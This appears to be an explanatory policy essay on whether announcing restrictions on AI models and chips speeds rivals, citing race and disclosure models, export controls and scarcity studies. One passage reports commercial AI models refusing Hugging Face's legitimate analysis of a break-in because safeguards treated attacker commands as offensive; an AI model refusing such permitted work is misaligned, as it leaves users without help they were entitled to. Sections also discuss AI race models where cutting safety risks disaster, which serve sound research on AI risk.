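# Do public restrictions on AI capabilities advertise them and accelerate rivals?

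## What the claim says and what would test it

A public restriction on artificial intelligence is a limit, announced by a developer or a government, on who may use a model, chip or technique. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such limits are usually meant to delay when criminals, hostile states or reckless competitors get the capability, and to give defenders time to prepare.

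Critics object that announcing a restriction undermines the delay it is meant to cause, because competitors learn from it that the model works and that someone thought it worth restricting. The objection has a weak form and a strong form, and people often argue for the weak one and then conclude the strong one. The weak form is that rivals learn something from a restriction, which is close to certain but settles very little on its own. The strong form is that rivals get the capability sooner than they otherwise would have, because they gain more from the news, and from the money and demand that follow it, than they lose by having no access.

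Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell apply the strong form of the claim to chips in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that the export controls may be achieving what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not.

### Models, weights, APIs and export controls

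A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve its performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that running a finished model costs vastly less than creating it. A rival who obtains the weights therefore avoids most of the development cost.

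An application programming interface, or API, lets customers use a model while the developer keeps the weights. The customer's software sends a request to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technologies or require a licence for it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. US controls cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department lists these items and decides on licences based on the item and its destination. For the most sensitive sales, it presumes that it will deny a licence, which some lawyers regard as an effective ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The American Action Forum,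 a policy institute, describes how the US government extended the controls from chips to chipmaking equipment, then to remote cloud computing, and in 2026 to foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

Export controls have to be public, because exporters can't obey a licensing rule they haven't seen. A government considering one is therefore mostly choosing between a public restriction and no restriction. A company has more freedom to restrict a capability without announcing it.

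### Silence, restriction and open release

A developer with a new capability can use it privately without announcing it. It can announce the capability but restrict access to its own staff or to selected outsiders through an API. Or it can release the model openly by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Staged release means moving through such steps over time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) records that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

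| Choice | What rivals learn | What rivals can copy |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing officially, though they may pick up leaks or make guesses from hiring and chip orders | Nothing, short of theft |
| Public restriction | That the capability exists, roughly how strong it is, and that its holder thinks it valuable or dangerous | No weights; outputs only, and only if they or someone who will pass outputs on has access |
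| Open release | All of that, plus whatever they can find out by taking the model apart | The model itself, for good |

Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so downloading the weights is of little practical help to many people who want to use it. But once copies are in circulation, nobody can recall them all, as Bengio and colleagues stress.

The middle row covers a wide range of cases. A developer who restricts a model may publish a detailed technical paper about it or only two paragraphs and a benchmark score, and the paper helps rivals much more. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) includes a schematic that relates openness about a capability to the skill needed to reproduce it. *Structured access* (2022), a chapter that argues for controlled, arm's-length use of AI systems, treats how to arrange access as a more useful question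 than what to share and what to conceal.

Restricting access to a model is easy to confuse with withholding information about it, but a developer can restrict access and still publish details. Bengio and colleagues rank release options from fully closed to fully open, and they place Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders cannot use, at the closed end. Google's researchers nevertheless published a paper on Flamingo in 2022, so their rivals knew a good deal about a model they couldn't use.

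Something similar is happening now with much stronger systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than those they sell, and that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public at all. Yet an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so every competitor now knows roughly what such a model can do. Mills also drew on more than two dozen sources, which suggests that companies of this size have trouble keeping such information secret.

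### How a restriction could speed rivals up

A public restriction could accelerate rivals by showing them that a capability is possible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory thinks a training method has a one in ten chance of working, would cost $200 million to try and would be worth $1 billion if it worked. The expected return is $100 million, less than the cost, so the laboratory passes. Then a competitor announces a restricted model that does what the method was supposed to do. Even without any technical details, the laboratory raises its estimate to one in two, and the expected return rises to $500 million. Bostrom (2011) argues in *Information Hazards* that showing that a nuclear bomb is possible can itself make someone else more likely to succeed in building one.

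The effect should be largest where doubt, rather than a lack of money or skill, holds rivals back. There is some evidence of this in AI. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of models resembling OpenAI's GPT-3, found that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories seemed to lack mainly the insight that such models would be so useful. It ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerating factor. But this is one researcher's judgement from a handful of cases, and the publicity had many sources besides the limits on access.

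Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One variety is the attention hazard, in which the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" raises the risk, even if the ideas or data are already known. He reasons that an adversary has to find a good way to do harm among countless possible ones, so anything that narrows the search helps. He adds that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices the effort may infer that the secret is valuable and invest more in it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

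Bostrom's scheme fits AI models fairly well. Withholding the weights addresses what he calls a data hazard, the danger from specific, detailed information. It doesn't address the danger from the general idea, and the announcement may add to the attention hazard, the danger from drawing attention to that idea. But Bostrom only catalogues these harms and expressly sets aside how common or serious they are, so citing the attention hazard shows that the mechanism is possible but not how large its effect is.

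Scarcity may make people want a product more, and investors may read a long waiting list as proof of a market. The extra demand helps rivals only if they have something reasonably close to sell. If they don't, buyers wait for the company that created the demand.

Substitution means building, funding or buying something else after losing access. A small case from July 2026 shows how quickly it can happen. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in and asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards treated the attacker's real commands as offensive material. The team then completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. Commey, who recounts the episode, notes that nobody ran a controlled comparison. The obstacle was also a safety filter,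 not an announced ban, but the case still shows a legitimate customer switching to a competing model after being refused.

### How a restriction could slow them down

The most obvious effect is that rivals have no weights to copy. They must raise money, buy computing power and train their own model, and they can't remove the safeguards from someone else's model or adapt it to new purposes. Theft remains possible, although as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case.

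Restricting a model also gives rivals fewer outputs to learn from. Distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher", is a cheap way to catch up. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites Alpaca, whose developers trained it on the output of an OpenAI model to get similar capabilities. If only the developer's staff can use a model, outsiders have nothing to distil. API access still allows some distillation, and how much depends on how many customers there are and how well the developer monitors them.

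The remaining effect is discouragement. A rival may learn from the announcement that it is much further behind than it thought, and invest elsewhere. This makes the question hard to settle by reasoning alone, because the same news can convince a rival that the capability is more likely to be possible but less likely to be profitable for whoever comes second.

How long a restriction delays an actor depends on who is shut out. Commey models an actor who lacks access but has several routes to an adequate substitute, such as independent development, theft, distillation, access through an intermediary or a foreign release. Each route has a constant yearly rate of success. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + …, and the expected wait is 1/λ years. Closing one route therefore hardly delays an actor with four good ones, but greatly delays an actor with no other.

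Commey also lets actors choose how hard to try, and those who value access more try harder. In these terms, the strong claim is that news of the restriction raises the value rivals place on the capability, which increases their effort and rate and shortens the wait. Raising the rate from 0.70 to 0.95, both values from Commey's baseline, would cut the expected wait from 1.43 years to 1.05, or by about four and a half months. But those rates are illustrative inputs, and Commey leaves effort that responds to the restriction itself for later work. Commey also lists the time sophisticated actors need to find a substitute among the things nobody has measured.

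### Sooner than what?

Much of the disagreement comes from not saying what a restriction is being compared with. Silence protects the weights too, so that protection isn't an advantage of restriction over silence. Compared with silence, a restriction helps rivals by proving the capability exists and drawing attention to it, and only discouragement could offset these effects. Compared with open release, these effects mostly disappear, because publishing a model advertises it at least as well as withholding it does. The strong claim then depends on scarcity and substitution, where customers who would have settled for the leader's model pay for a rival's development instead. Someone can consistently believe that a restriction speeds rivals up relative to silence and slows them down relative to release.

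The claim also assumes that a company can keep its capabilities secret. Bostrom suggests that it may be infeasible to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond the enemy's level. If AI is similar, saying nothing would keep rivals ignorant for a few months at most, and the fair comparison is between announcing now and a leak later.

### What a good test needs

Showing that a restriction sped up a rival requires knowing what the rival would have done without it. The best evidence is a dated plan, such as a budget, a chip order or a project that someone started, enlarged or cancelled. The restriction didn't cause a plan that is older than it, but the case is much stronger if the plan changed shortly after the restriction and the people who changed it gave the restriction as their reason at the time.

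Where rivals' earlier plans aren't available, the earlier trend has to serve as the baseline. China's government began its most ambitious drive for domestic chips in 2014 and 2015, years before the American controls of 2022, so growth in Chinese chipmaking after 2022 supports the strong claim only to the extent that it exceeds the earlier trend. A test also has to account for shared causes of progress. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes Mythos's dangerous abilities to general improvements rather than special training in hacking. Rivals working on the same general improvements would presumably have reached similar abilities even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

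Publication dates can mislead about how quickly rivals followed a model or responded to a restriction. *Frontier AI Regulation* tabulates how long other developers took to follow notable models, and includes a caution about Gopher, DeepMind's successor to GPT-3. DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021, about a year and a half after GPT-3, but the documentation suggests that the model already existed in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. Using the publication date more than doubles the gap. A rival model that comes out days after a restriction must have been in training well before it, so it is evidence of what the rival had already decided to do, and at most the announcement hurried the launch.

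Such errors matter because the gaps between closed and open-weight models are now short. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Misdating a rival's work by a few months is enough to create or hide an effect of that size. Commey recommends recording separately when a developer announces a model, when it opens hosted access, when it publishes the weights, and when a given group can use the model.

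Many of the people making claims about this have an interest in the answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He may have been right, but he runs Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic also has products to sell. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on the developer, whether or not it improves security, and that open release can serve a company just as well by undercutting a competitor's product. Similarly, officials who imposed a control have a reason to say that it works, and chipmakers who lost sales have a reason to say that it backfired. A statement that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it, and a decision that cost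 somebody money is stronger evidence than either.

By this standard, headlines, search traffic and a competitor's boasts are evidence only for the weak form. Supporting the strong form requires evidence that a rival changed course because of the restriction, and a reason to think that it gained more time than it lost. The available cases are also a biased sample, because secrets that never came out can't be studied, which leaves only the restrictions that people heard about and the secrets that were eventually revealed.

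## What theories of races and disclosure predict

News that a capability exists can bring a doubtful laboratory into a race. Suppose the prize is worth 10, entering costs 4, and the laboratory puts its chance of success at 0.3. Its expected return is 3, less than the cost, so it stays out. If a competitor's announcement raises that estimate to 0.9, the expected return rises to 9 and the laboratory enters. The news does not change the decision if the estimate was already above 0.4, since the laboratory would have entered anyway, or if it remains below 0.4 after the announcement.

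If coming second is worth only 4, however, the expected return after the news is 3.6, and the laboratory stays out even though it is now much surer that the capability can be built. If the laboratory had already put the chance of success at 0.8, it would have entered anyway for an expected return of 8, so the news does not change its decision.

At these prices, a laboratory needs a chance of success above 0.4 to enter. News of a competitor's success therefore brings in only laboratories whose estimated chance rises from below 0.4 to above it, and only if the prize is still worth having for a laboratory that comes second.

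### A competitor's success as good and bad news

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, models a race between firms that don't know the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that research succeeds. When a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage, a firm learns that the rival is ahead and more likely to win. It also learns that the project may be easier than it thought, an effect that earlier models left out. The firm may speed up or slow down, depending on which effect is larger.

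A competitor's success can substantially shorten the time a laboratory expects to need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory thinks a project is equally likely to be easy, taking two years on average, or hard, taking ten. It therefore expects to need six years. If a competitor then succeeds within a year of starting, the laboratory should put the chance that the project is easy at about 80%, because easy projects succeed within a year about 39% of the time and hard ones about 10%. Its expected wait falls to 3.6 years. If the competitor had worked for a year without success, the expected wait would have risen to 6.8 years.

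In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), firms that see no success grow pessimistic, cut their research and sometimes leave the race. So a developer who keeps a success secret may discourage competitors who would have expected to hear of one, because they may take the silence as a sign that the approach doesn't work.

Something like Choi's good news has already prompted an AI company to act. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough. OpenAI was responding only to rumours, though, as nobody had announced a restriction.

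*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) points out that firms in Choi's model can't hide a success. In its own model they can, and after a certain time none of them discloses an intermediate success. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, argues that disclosing one signals commitment to the project and may persuade a rival to quit, which can outweigh the help the disclosure gives the rival. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, finds that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't revealed one and research is costly. In Kim and Poggi (2025), *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing.

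Frontier AI research is expensive, which favours announcing, and many people in the industry think the prize is enormous, which favours keeping quiet. A company that expected its announcement mainly to spur competitors would have a reason not to make it, so companies' announcements are weak evidence that they expect to discourage competitors or that they benefit in another way, such as by gaining customers.

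### What competitors infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out what buyers should infer when a seller who could prove a product's quality chooses not to. Suppose products score anywhere from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and everyone knows that each seller has a trustworthy certificate of its product's score. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 would show its certificate. Buyers would then assume that the silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 would show theirs too, and so on, until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent has the lowest score.

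Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this chain stops if buyers aren't sure the seller has a certificate. If half the sellers have one, those who score below about 41 can keep quiet, because buyers can't tell them from sellers with nothing to show. If nine in ten have one, the cut-off falls to about 24. *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises research that applies Dye's assumption to firms trying out a new method, where firms can learn from one another's results whether the method works.

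An AI company wants investors and customers to think it is strong, but it wants competitors to think there is nothing to chase. Investors and customers know that every leading company has something in the laboratory, so they may take silence to mean that it isn't much. This puts pressure on a company to announce a model even if it has decided not to sell it. With competitors, the company can prove that it has a model by showing it, but it can hardly prove that it has no better one. Competitors are therefore in the position Dye describes, and silence protects the company fairly well. Silence protects it less as people come to assume that leading companies always hold something stronger than they sell, but an announcement then also tells competitors less that they didn't already believe.

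### A warning that competitors also hear

In Ding's main model, a laboratory finds a dangerous capability and can publish proof of the danger. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, for instance by repairing software. A competitor also reads it and decides whether to make its next large investment sooner. Advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often, so the competitor infers that the laboratory may have a lead worth contesting, even though the warning contains no direct evidence of how advanced its research is. But the competitor also learns that rushing is riskier than it thought, and an accident would harm it too.

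Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they withhold warnings more often, and the competitor discounts the warnings it does see. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay quiet that speeding up after the remaining warnings would no longer be worthwhile. Ding finds that, over a wide range of conditions, the competitor therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

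In Ding's numerical example, speeding up after a warning lowers the competitor's payoff by 6 and adds 10 only if the other laboratory really is advanced, so the competitor must be at least 60% sure of that to speed up. The laboratory that gives the warning wants to avoid a shared accident and to collect any outside reward for speaking up, such as a subsidy or good publicity. The table follows from Ding's formulas and covers laboratories with a dangerous finding.

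| Outside reward for warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the competitor speeds up | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.7 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

With no outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model, even though some of them set off a chase. Both the warning and the chase hurt the laboratory, and its only benefit is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so it warns only when the protection outweighs the added danger. That guarantee is weaker if the laboratory also gains from the publicity. If Altman was right that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were marketing, then Anthropic's willingness to give them is much weaker evidence of whether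 they made anyone safer.

The model also implies that governments could accelerate competitors by requiring laboratories to publish dangerous findings. When disclosure is voluntary, a competitor has to allow for the possibility that the most advanced laboratories are staying silent. Under a mandate it doesn't, so it treats each report as stronger evidence of a lead. In Ding's example, the competitor would speed up after every mandatory report, compared with 61% of the time after a voluntary warning at the third row's reward.

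Ding proposes adding a confidential channel to defenders that the competitor can't see. When a channel that gives somewhat less protection than public warnings is added to them at the same reward, the chance of a chase after a public warning falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. The chance falls because advanced laboratories can report privately when they would lose too much from a chase. Ding assumes that nothing leaks, which is a strong assumption when hundreds of engineers have to repair the software.

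The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the competitor still being able to contest the lead. Ding notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage the competitor. The model also leaves out direct claims of progress. Real announcements usually include test scores, so competitors don't have to infer progress from a warning.

In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), rivals suspect that the danger is exaggerated, whereas Ding's competitor believes it is real. Two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Because they fear losing their place in the race, both may demand such strong evidence before acting that even a compelling warning doesn't lead to joint action. A laboratory that discloses selectively to make the danger look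 worse undermines trust in the evidence the two share. Warnings are most credible when the recipient is close to being able to check the evidence for itself.

This last condition is a problem for anyone restricting a model, because the competitors who can check a warning are those closest to having the capability, and they are also best placed to pursue it. Other competitors may believe the announcement's capability claims, which come with scores and demonstrations, but dismiss its warning as marketing. They would then have Ding's reason to speed up without the confirmed danger that holds his competitor back.

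### Races in which safety costs speed

Another family of models is about whether rivals take more risks when they know each other's strength. The starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much effort to divert from performance to safety. The team with the best performance always wins, and the less effort it put into safety, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster that harms everyone. If the rivalry is bitter enough, the race can become more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

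Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, keep the trade-off but draw two states' capabilities at random from a known range. Each state picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its performance is its capability minus its safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that there is no disaster. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus "enmity" if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity measures how much a state minds losing.

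The chance of winning depends on the gap in performance and on a decisiveness parameter, *m*: P(1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are the two performances. A performance lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 52% chance when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

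In that extreme case, with both capabilities public, the laggard is willing to cut safety until winning would be no better for it than letting the leader win. The leader cuts just enough to stay ahead. If enmity is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 or more in capability can choose complete safety. A leader ahead by 0.45 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster, and one ahead by only 0.09 chooses 0.1, which makes disaster 90% likely. Public knowledge of capabilities therefore makes a race safer when the rivals are unequal and more dangerous when they are nearly equal.

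When each state knows only its own capability, strong states choose more safety and weak ones less, so the danger in a decisive race arises when both are weak. When capabilities are public, the danger arises when the states are nearly tied. Widening the range of possible capabilities makes both situations rarer, but it reduces the chance of two weak states faster than the chance of a near tie. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge when races are decisive and the range is wide enough.

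Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge when luck plays a large part in who wins. Cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so even rivals who know they are level won't risk a disaster for it. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. A third condition, in which states don't know even their own capability, is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but real states know something about their own capability.

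The paper's historical examples suggest that revealing capabilities can speed up a race or slow it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States, which had given its own satellite little priority, hurried and launched one four months later. That was fast enough to show that much of the work was already done. In the missile race of the same years, the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, Khrushchev encouraged the belief with boasts, and the Americans built fast. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race.

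These models estimate the risk of disaster, not how soon rivals develop a capability, so they bear on the claim about acceleration only through the pressure to put speed before safety. They also treat the race as a one-off contest. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes that the Armstrong model is static, so nobody in it can watch a rival and respond. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers against changing their views too much because of any single model, including their own. They tentatively conclude that revealing capabilities helps in the early, uncertain stages of a technology.

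### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also reward a laggard for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. The model for this deal is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that forgo nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have, although alliances also explain some of the restraint.

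Sharing knowledge with the laggard keeps it close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so both sides have a continuing reason to comply with a deal, even if neither can monitor the other perfectly. Payments don't give both sides that reason. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and a laggard who foresees this won't agree to the deal. If the leader instead pays a lump sum in advance, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

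Whether the leader and the laggard can strike a bargain depends on the size of the gap between them. If modest AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out of the race when the laggard is far enough behind. If those advances bring more benefit, and being first to a transformative AI matters a great deal, the two can avoid a race only when the laggard is close enough to force a deal. Stafford and Trager find that under some conditions a bargain is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

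For restrictions, the argument favours limited, conditional access over a flat refusal, because a competitor or foreign government that gets nothing from the leader has no benefits to lose by racing. But the leader has to share something a laggard can use without learning how to build the dangerous part. This is hard with AI models, since a customer can train its own model on the outputs (distillation). The nuclear bargain also relied on inspectors and on material that is difficult to hide.

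Secrecy can also lead to a race, because firms that can't see one another's progress may speed up on suspicion. The simple investment example leaves this out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms could both keep to a safe pace, but either might speed up in private and build a lasting lead before the other noticed. The prospect that discovery would set off a race helps deter them. The paper concludes that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy it, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

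A little transparency may be worse than none, though. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, summarises a race model in which faster detection at first makes it more attractive to free-ride on the other side's halt, and supports a halt only once it is fast enough. Trust matters as much as detection speed. When firms have little trust in one another's rationality, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster, and when trust is high, the danger of an endless race nearly vanishes.

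### Revealing a secret weapon

Military planners have faced the choice between silence and announcement for much longer. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study "clandestine capabilities", which fail or work much less well once an adversary knows of them. A state gets no deterrence from such a capability while hiding it, but may lose the capability by revealing it. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. A spy ring told the Soviets, who responded, and the Americans took years to recover part of the ability (Green and Long 2017, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*).

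Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that in a long peacetime competition, whether a state should reveal a capability depends on whether it has other ways of doing the same job and on how quickly and cheaply the adversary could respond with countermeasures. A state should hide a unique capability that is easy to counter, such as CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the 1980s for disrupting Soviet military command. It can reveal a replaceable capability to an adversary who will respond slowly. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic to prove that the Soviets were lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets.

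Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests a middle course of showing what a system can do while hiding the technical data. Green and Long describe American deception over stealth aircraft in the 1980s in similar terms. An AI company does something close to this when it announces a model but keeps the weights private. Holmes adds that a completely secret system may perform badly because nobody has practised with it. A developer who lets no outsider test a model faces the same risk.

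In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), a published exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog objected to the argument because an adversary who learns of a capability may copy it as well as counter it. A navy that couldn't hide its submarines from a new sensor might still build the sensor. The framework can partly account for this, since a bureaucracy too slow to counter a capability may also be too slow to copy it, but a country can be bad at one and good at the other.

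For AI, the diffusion objection is the more important half. A language model isn't clandestine in this sense, because it keeps working after rivals hear of it. The software flaws it discovers are clandestine, since they lose their value to an attacker once the software's makers repair them. But while a military planner fears countermeasures, a company that announces a model's hacking skill wants defenders to take them. The point about uniqueness applies better to AI. Announcing a skill gives away little and gives defenders time if several competitors are within months of it, but it gives away much more if one company is years ahead.

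### How far AI firms match these models

The models differ most over how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is probably decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because everyone knows how resources turn into results. Much of today's model development is like this, since a developer who trains a larger version of last year's model has a fairly good idea of what it will get. If so, publishing a close competitor's scores is dangerous. But several companies sell similar models at once, and winning a round of testing doesn't shut the others out, which suggests that the stakes of each round are low. The stakes would be much higher if AI systems came to improve themselves so fast that a small lead became permanent, a possibility that Stafford and Trager take seriously. The more strongly a laboratory's leaders believe this will happen,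 the more they will behave as though the race were decisive, whether or not it is.

The uncertainty about difficulty that Choi describes fits some AI capabilities much better than others. Competitors who train on similar data with similar methods mostly expect to reach each other's general level, so they resemble the laboratory that already put its chance at 0.8. The news can still change their priorities, since a laboratory that was going to get good at hacking eventually may work on it sooner after a competitor shows its value. Doubt is greater about unfamiliar methods, and among governments and investors who don't follow the research closely.

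In nearly all of these models, the rival also has nothing to copy. Ding's example compares a public warning with no warning, and the race models compare public knowledge with private knowledge. None of them includes a leader that releases its weights. They can support the claim that a restriction speeds rivals up compared with silence, but a comparison with open release needs a model like Commey's, which has separate routes to a substitute.

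Most of these models also have only two players, while AI has dozens, and one announcement can move competitors in opposite directions. Suppose three laboratories each face a cost of 4, and an announcement raises each one's estimated chance of success to 0.9. The first had put its chance at 0.3 and sells in a protected home market, where coming second overall is still worth 10. It now expects 9, so it enters. The second had put its chance at 0.8 and also still values second place at 10, so it keeps investing. The third had also been investing on an estimate of 0.8, but it sells to the leader's customers and now values second place at 4. It expects 3.6, so it quits. The number of active laboratories hasn't changed, but as a group they are now harder for the leader's government to reach.

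*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, is relevant if an announcement instead brings in more laboratories than it drives out. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed, and development becomes faster and more dangerous.

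## Measured effects of scarcity, secrecy orders and embargoes

The race models show that an announcement can speed rivals up or slow them down, but their numbers are mostly illustrative. Outside AI, researchers have measured some of the same mechanisms. Psychologists have tested how much more people want something that is hard to get. Economists have studied what happened when a government kept thousands of inventions secret, and when war or trade policy cut manufacturers off from a supplier.

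None of this work traces a restriction's effects all the way to a rival's success, but it suggests a pattern to test on AI. Hiding an invention that few people know about should slow later work on it, while denying people a product they already use should direct money and invention towards substitutes. If both are right, a restriction is most likely to backfire when a company suddenly withdraws a popular product, and least likely when it holds back something no outsider has used.

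### Wanting what is scarce

In *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) asked 146 female students to taste and rate a chocolate chip cookie from a jar that held either ten cookies or two. In some sessions a second experimenter swapped a jar of ten for a jar of two. He explained either that his own participants had eaten more than he expected or that he had taken the wrong jar by accident. The table averages two versions of the experiment, which differed in how many participants the students thought were still to come.

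| Cookies in the jar | Wish to eat more (1 = very much, 9 = not at all) | Suggested price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten | 5.6 | 46 cents |
| Always two | 4.2 | 51 cents |
| Ten, cut to two by accident | 3.5 | 57 cents |
| Ten, cut to two because others ate them | 2.6 | 66 cents |

The students wanted more of the scarce cookies, especially when the supply had fallen because other people were eating them, but they didn't think those cookies tasted better. When a jar had always held two cookies, the suggested price wasn't statistically significantly higher.

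The researchers then reran four of the conditions with 66 students and questioned them closely about what they thought the experiment was for. Thirteen had guessed its purpose. Among the other 53, the pattern reappeared, though several differences could have been due to chance. With all 66 included, scarcity had no effect. A modern replication would need many more participants and a rule set in advance for whom to exclude.

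Similar experiments have often failed to replicate. According to FORRT's *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences*, a catalogue entry on a different product-scarcity study, O'Donnell and colleagues repeated that study in 2021 and found no effect. People chose 2.92 kinds of vegetable on average when supplies were scarce and 2.86 when they were plentiful. According to Collins's *Replicating scarcity*, this was part of an audit that repeated 20 scarcity studies. Only four gave a significant result the second time, and six pointed in the opposite direction from the original. Many of the audited studies were about shortages of money, though, so the audit only partly tests whether people want scarce goods more.

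Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal (2022), in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, pooled 416 results from 131 studies and found that signs of scarcity modestly raise people's intention to buy, by 0.31 standard deviations. That would put the average person who saw such a sign ahead of about 62% of those who didn't. It would take some 20,000 unpublished null results to make the effect statistically insignificant, so it probably isn't zero. But the effect on actual purchases may well be smaller than 0.31, because journals prefer positive findings and people don't always buy what they say they will.

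The kind of scarcity seems to matter too. Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, find that people are more likely to buy something scarce if high demand caused the shortage than if the seller restricted supply. A laboratory that refuses to sell an AI model on safety grounds is restricting supply, whereas a waiting list for a popular model reflects high demand. Worchel and colleagues suspected that limiting access would have a weaker effect than a dwindling quantity, since limited access doesn't suggest that the thing is running out. Barton and colleagues considered only market shortages, which leaves out legal bans, the closest equivalent to an export control.

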